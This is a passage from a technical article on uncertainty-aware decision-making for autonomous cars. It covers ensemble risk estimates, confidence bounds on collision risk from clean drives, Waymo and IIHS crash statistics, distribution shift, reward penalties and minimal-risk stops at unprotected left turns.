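Each trigger fires when its measure exceeds a set percentile of recent values. Using a percentile avoids the need to choose a fixed threshold in advance, but the percentile does not correspond to a tolerated probability of error. If the measure stabilizes, it will exceed the percentile on about the same share of steps even after the car has learned the traffic well.

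Once the expert has taken over, the car can take back control early if its own action is likely enough to be better:

$$P_{\text{imp}} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_l-\mu_E}{\sqrt{\sigma_l^2+\sigma_E^2}}\right).$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the heads' CVaR estimates, for the car's action ($l$) and the expert's ($E$). Each $\sigma$ should shrink as data accumulate, unlike the standard deviations in C-HAC.

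The formula still treats the two sets of estimates as independent, so it discards some information that UBRL keeps by comparing both actions within each network. In the earlier example, where all ten networks valued the learned action 0.05 above the baseline's, $P_{\text{imp}}$ would be only about 60 percent.

With the best settings, advice raised the success rate from 67.0 to 73.5 percent in fairly dense traffic and from 55.3 to 60.7 percent in the densest. The gains are modest compared with the standard deviations of about 3 to 7 percentage points, with three training runs per method. Abouelazm and colleagues count collisions, leaving the road and running out of time together as failures, so a lower failure rate does not necessarily mean fewer collisions. Taking back control early slightly reduced success at the best setting, where advice was available for half of training, but raised it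 from 64 to 72 percent when advice was available for three quarters of training.

The aleatoric measure was also useful after training. A version that braked to a stop whenever the measure exceeded its 90th percentile on a validation set succeeded in 76 percent of drives in fairly dense traffic, the highest rate reported for that density. This braking rule did not directly take lack of data into account.

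Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, also measure both uncertainties. Their system, RUDC, trains five critics and a policy that maximises the average of their CVaRs over the worst 25 percent of outcomes. This reverses DCP's calculation, which averages outcomes within each model and then takes the lowest result. In the left-turn example, the two rules can disagree in either direction:

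| Rule | Four models predict no collisions, one predicts a 0.8% risk | All five models predict a 0.4% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average return | 5.9: wait | 8.0: turn |
| Average CVaR over the worst 25% | 6.7: turn | 1.8: wait |

RUDC accounts for disagreement in a separate safety filter, which adjusts the policy's acceleration and steering to keep a distance from other vehicles. The filter assumes that those vehicles hold their speed and direction, and a learned correction compensates for prediction errors. The filter relaxes the distance constraint when total uncertainty is below its 95th percentile and tightens it when uncertainty is above that level. Relaxing the constraint gives up part of the formal guarantee, because the car can then move slightly past the edge of the region defined as safe. That region includes a distance buffer, so crossing the edge does not necessarily cause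 a collision.

The total uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the epistemic and aleatoric variances. In busy traffic, this can hide a lack of data. If the aleatoric standard deviation is 20 and the epistemic one rises from 1 to 8, the total rises by less than 8 percent. *A Unified Uncertainty-aware exploration* (2024) argues against adding the two because doing so leads to excessive risk-taking when a program explores. RUDC uses the total to restrict actions, so that objection does not directly apply, but the filter could still relax its constraint in a situation that was rare in the critics' training data.

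In a test with left turns in denser traffic than usual, one version of RUDC completed 86.3 percent of drives, broke a safety rule or collided in 7.9 percent, and got stuck in 5.8 percent. The best of the other methods completed 81.6 percent, broke a rule or collided in 16.5 percent, and got stuck in 1.9 percent. RUDC had about half as many violations and collisions, but it got stuck more often and drove more slowly, at 6.7 instead of 8.4 metres per second. The comparison tests the CVaR objective, the ensemble and the filter together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

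Borhan, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use one uncertainty signal to adjust the network's attention to each road user, how randomly the policy explores and how it adapts to new surroundings. The epistemic part of the signal comes from an ensemble of critics, and the aleatoric part comes from predicted variances. They report more successful drives and fewer infractions than strong baselines across different towns, traffic and weather. Sharing one signal keeps the parts of the system consistent, but only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to explore further.

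## When a high bound does not prevent collisions

A car that always takes the manoeuvre with the highest bound can still crash. The recorded drives may be too few to reveal a rare collision, or traffic may have changed since. The reward may penalise a crash too lightly, and sometimes the planner has no safe manoeuvre to choose from.

### How many clean drives a low collision rate needs

To show with 95 percent confidence that a collision risk is below $p$, engineers need about $3/p$ attempts without a collision. This is the limit used for the 20 clean turns, solved for the number of attempts $n$:

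$$n \approx \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

A limit of one collision in a million turns therefore takes about three million clean turns.

Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for road deaths in a 2016 report for RAND, a US research organisation. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the report, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they match that rate. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The requirement would also be higher for fatal crashes than for deaths, because one crash can kill several people.

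By June 2026, one fleet had driven almost the distance that in 2016 seemed to show test driving could never be enough. Waymo's public data page, *Safety Impact*, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through that month. Waymo still considers this too few miles to judge fatal crashes separately.

### From a fleet's crash rate to one junction

For less severe crashes, the evidence is much stronger. The table gives Waymo's rates per 100 million miles on surface streets, alongside the company's benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. The intervals are calculated from the crash counts with the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses. (The counts in the first and last rows follow from its published rates and differences.)

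| Type of crash | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate (95% interval) | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 182 | 67 (58–78) | 377 |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at a junction | 15 | 5.5 (3.1–9.1) | 149 |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 32 (26–40) | 62 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 2.6 (1.0–5.3) | 34 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 9 | 3.3 (1.5–6.3) | 24 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 1.1 (0.2–3.2) | 21 |

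These are a company's figures about its own cars, though they come from crash reports that federal rules require. The any-injury crash rate for human drivers is adjusted upward for crashes not reported to the police, and the intervals do not include the uncertainty in that adjustment.

An outside analysis also finds a large difference. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 0.32 times that of human drivers (95 percent interval 0.25 to 0.40).

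The intervals widen quickly when the data are divided by crash type or city. There were only three crashes with cyclists, so the ratio of 1.19 had an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. In Austin, Waymo had two crashes in roughly 560,000 miles, a rate 3 percent above that of human drivers. An exact interval for two crashes runs from about an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes there than its human benchmark.

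None of this applies to other developers' cars. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver.

A fleet's rate also averages over several software versions, while a lower confidence bound applies to one policy. Waymo pools all its driverless miles because dividing them would weaken the statistics. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, so more than a third of the total comes from the following six months. A fault in the newest release could be hard to see in the pooled rate.

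For a planner at a particular junction, the bigger problem is that most miles are easy. Suppose situation $s$ comes up $f_s$ times per million miles, and the fleet has at most $r_U$ crashes per million miles overall. The crashes in that situation cannot outnumber all crashes together, so its risk is at most

$$p_s \le \frac{r_U}{f_s}.$$

With Waymo's upper limit of 0.78 injury crashes per million miles, a type of turn made 100 times per million miles has at most a 0.78 percent risk of an injury crash. For a type of turn made once per million miles, the limit is 78 percent, which is too high to be useful. The fleet would have made such a turn about 271 times. If 3 percent of those turns had ended in an injury crash, they would account for only eight of the 182 injury crashes.

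Counting attempts at similar turns would give a much better limit. If all 271 attempts had ended without an injury, the risk would be below 1.1 percent. Waymo's public files give crashes and miles by area, but a planner needs counts of manoeuvres.

The best way to handle rare collisions is to combine road miles with other evidence. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's December 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, argues that nobody develops a vehicle without taking precautions that justify some confidence before it drives. Road miles matter for how much they add to that confidence. In the left-turn example, if the prior evidence were worth 200 clean turns, 138 more would be needed before turning at once ranks above waiting.

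Part of that evidence can come from simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with its own software. In simulation, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This method tests rare dangers without waiting for them to occur. But simulated driving is as good evidence as real driving only if the simulated traffic behaves like real traffic, and reconstructions of past crashes do not cover new kinds of crash.

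### When the road no longer matches the data

Even 3,000 clean turns are good evidence about the next turn only if it is like them. According to the mailing-list post, the assumption that nothing changes is "normally wrong".

Suppose a car has made 3,000 immediate turns without a collision, so the bound for turning immediately is 9.5. A diversion then brings faster traffic through the junction, and the collision risk rises to 3 percent per turn. The average value of turning immediately falls to −5.3, but the old recordings keep its bound high. If collisions occur at the average rate, the planner keeps choosing to turn immediately until the 24th collision, about 800 turns after the change, when waiting ranks higher. The calculation fails because it treats old and new turns as samples from the same distribution.

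Discarding old data makes the planner respond faster. If it counts only the latest 400 turns, one collision is enough to make it wait. However, even 400 turns without a collision cannot show that the risk is below 0.75 percent, so the bound for turning can never rise above 6.2. Discarding old data therefore removes much of the evidence for a low risk, and the planner still starts waiting only after a collision.

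Moving to a new place breaks a different assumption, that the recorded situations are comparable with the one ahead. Human drivers' injury crash rates in Waymo's benchmark range from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers also varies, from 65 percent in Los Angeles to 90 percent in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has yet to deploy. Waymo's current cities also get hardly any snow, so a large record from them provides little evidence about driving on snow.

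Developers can limit the car to an operational design domain, a stated set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it may drive. This is the most direct protection against unfamiliar surroundings, but Zhou and colleagues object in their left-turn paper that it covers only dangers somebody has foreseen or already met. For example, a road inside the permitted area can still have a fallen tree across it.

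Perception errors break the assumption that the planner knows the true state. Suppose the sensors sometimes miss an oncoming car, causing a collision in 1 of every 100 immediate turns. Turning immediately is then worth 4.9, less than the 6 for waiting. But if the car is missing from the planner's input, every traffic model simulates an empty road and gives turning a value of 10. Because the models all agree, comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

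Bounds calculated from the outcomes of real drives are better in this respect, because a collision lowers the return whether or not the sensors detected the other car first. These bounds hold as long as the sensors fail no more often than they did during those drives. Simulations give similar protection only if they include realistic sensor errors, and many don't. *TeraSim* (2025) ran about 6,000 test episodes with Autoware Universe and estimated one crash every 240 miles, but it gave the planner the true positions of surrounding objects. Zhou and colleagues likewise limit their left-turn method to planning and leave perception to future work. In the T-junction study, they treat sensor error as separate from the uncertainty they measure.

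Other drivers may also react differently to the new policy than they did to the old one. This would break the assumption that traffic responds to a given state and action as it did in the recordings. For example, drivers who learn that a driverless car always brakes may start to pull out in front of it. The state does not include what they have learned, so the same positions and speeds could then lead to different behaviour.

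Rear-end crashes are an obvious place to look for such reactions. They make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and the company's advantage over human drivers is smallest there. Teoh and colleagues counted two-vehicle rear-end crashes and found that the Waymo car was in front in 13 and behind in two. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) considers whether abrupt braking by automated cars could cause drivers to hit them, but finds no sign of this in how the cars were moving at impact. The crash data are therefore consistent with ordinary human inattention, and they do not show how traffic would respond to a new policy.

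Engineers can learn how other road users react to the new policy only by driving it. They can introduce it on a few cars, compute the bound from those cars' own drives and expand gradually. But a small fleet encounters few rare situations, so data is again scarce. Road users' reactions may also change again when driverless cars are common.

### What a collision costs

The bound applies to whatever reward engineers choose. Zhou and colleagues note that their method works with any form of reward, including one with terms for comfort, local traffic rules or passengers' preferences. A policy can therefore have a high bound under a badly chosen reward and still have a high collision risk.

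In the left-turn example, turning immediately ranked above waiting after 338 clean turns. If a collision returned −50 instead of −500, 43 clean turns would be enough. The table holds the number of clean waiting attempts fixed at 3,000.

| Return for a collision | Clean turns before turning outranks waiting | Collision risk that could still remain |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 43 | 6.7% |
| −500 | 338 | 0.88% |
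| −5,000 | 1,667 | 0.18% |
| −50,000 | 2,778 | 0.11% |
| −500,000 | 2,977 | 0.10% |

With a penalty of −50, the planner would start turning while the data still allowed for a collision in one turn out of 15. A heavier penalty helps at first, but the last two rows barely differ. When the penalty is very large, the bounds depend almost entirely on the limits on collision risk. The limit for waiting is 0.1 percent because only 3,000 attempts were recorded, so however large the penalty, the planner needs no more evidence for turning than it has for waiting.

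The accepted risk also depends on the return from the alternative. Suppose traffic is so heavy that waiting returns −10 instead of 6. With a collision at −500, turning outranks waiting after 74 turns without a collision, when its collision risk could still be 4 percent. The heavier traffic has not made the turn any safer. The planner's reward subtracts points for every step at a standstill. With the speed weight assumed in the earlier braking example, the penalty for six seconds at a standstill equals the penalty for a collision.

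A separate constraint avoids this exchange. Let $C^U_\pi(s,D)$ be an upper confidence limit on the probability that policy $\pi$ leads to a collision. The planner then solves

$$\max_\pi\; V^L_\pi(s,D) \quad\text{subject to}\quad C^U_\pi(s,D) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the highest collision risk that engineers accept. It first rejects every candidate above that limit, then ranks the rest by their bounds. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ percent, turning needs 2,995 clean attempts whether waiting returns 6 or −10. Such a constraint would also have separated crashes from stalls in the T-junction study, where the reward scores both as zero.

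Engineers still have to choose $\varepsilon$, and a value that looks small can be far too high. At 0.1 percent, a fleet making 10,000 unprotected left turns a day could have ten collisions a day. Human drivers have about one injury crash at a junction per 670,000 miles, according to Waymo's benchmark. If they made one unprotected left turn every ten miles, and all those crashes happened during such turns, their risk would be one in 67,000 turns. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a policy matches that rate would take about 200,000 turns without an injury crash.

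A single limit also treats every collision alike, as the −500 penalty does. In 41 percent of the collisions that Waymo reported (excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists), the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Engineers could set a stricter limit for serious injuries, but these are so rare that direct evidence about any one manoeuvre would take far longer to collect.

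### When every candidate has a low bound

Suppose a car is halfway through its turn when the oncoming driver accelerates. Braking returns 0 if nobody gets hurt, but its collision risk could be as high as 18 percent, so its bound is −90. The collision risk of completing the turn could be as high as 31 percent, and its bound is −150. The planner brakes because −90 is higher. Braking may be the right decision, but it is still dangerous, and the danger cannot be detected from the ranking alone.

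Comparing the learned policy with a baseline has the same weakness, because a baseline that would probably crash is easy to beat. The left-turn tests by Zhou and colleagues excluded unavoidable collisions, so they provide little evidence about this problem.

With an absolute threshold, the planner can at least identify the problem. It could require a bound above some fixed value, but a low bound may reflect only a long delay. A limit on collision risk, such as $\varepsilon$, is easier to interpret. Before deployment, engineers can reject a policy that exceeds this limit, but a moving car has to do something, so the planner needs a fallback for when every candidate fails.

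The usual fallback is a minimal-risk stop, which brings the car to a standstill in the safest place it can reach. If the car has not yet entered the junction, stopping at the line normally causes only a delay. It can then wait for traffic to clear or ask for help. Waymo's cars can ask a human agent about an unusual situation, which gives the planner evidence missing from its recordings. Contacting an agent takes time, however, so it is of little use when another car is about to hit the vehicle.

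If the car stops halfway across the junction, it may be in the oncoming lane. An oncoming driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 27.5 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, and about 51 metres from 15 metres per second. If the cars are 35 metres apart, the stop causes a collision only at the higher speed. Stopping can also surprise the driver behind.

Crash reports show that automated cars are often stationary when a crash happens. Jang compared driverless cars' crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers:

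| Type of crash | Driverless cars stationary at impact | Human-driven cars stationary at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles crossing on straight paths | 20.0% | 0.4% |
| One vehicle turning into another's path | 41.7% | 5.4% |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 64.7% | 6.3% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 52.1% | 64.6% |

These shares do not prove that stopping causes crashes. Jang's data include only crashes, not stops that ended safely, and stopping before being hit may have made some impacts milder. Some crash types may also be wrong, because a language model assigned them from written reports and agreed with the coded records in 74 percent of the cases that could be checked. Still, the figures are a reason not to assign stopping a collision risk of zero.

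Fleet crash rates reflect some of this danger. Waymo counts crashes in which another vehicle runs into one of its cars stopped in the road. But its comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, such as when two other vehicles collide while avoiding it.

Moving to a safer stopping place also has risks. Teoh and colleagues cite a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. After an impact like that, even a short drive to the roadside can be worse than staying in place.

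The planner therefore has to estimate the collision risk of stopping in each place, as it does for any other manoeuvre. Before entering a junction, it should also check that it can either stop safely or get all the way across. An unprotected left turn usually includes a stretch where the only safe option is to finish crossing, so the car needs enough evidence for the whole crossing before it commits. If another driver does something unexpected during that stretch, the planner has to choose between stopping and continuing, probably with very few recorded examples of either.
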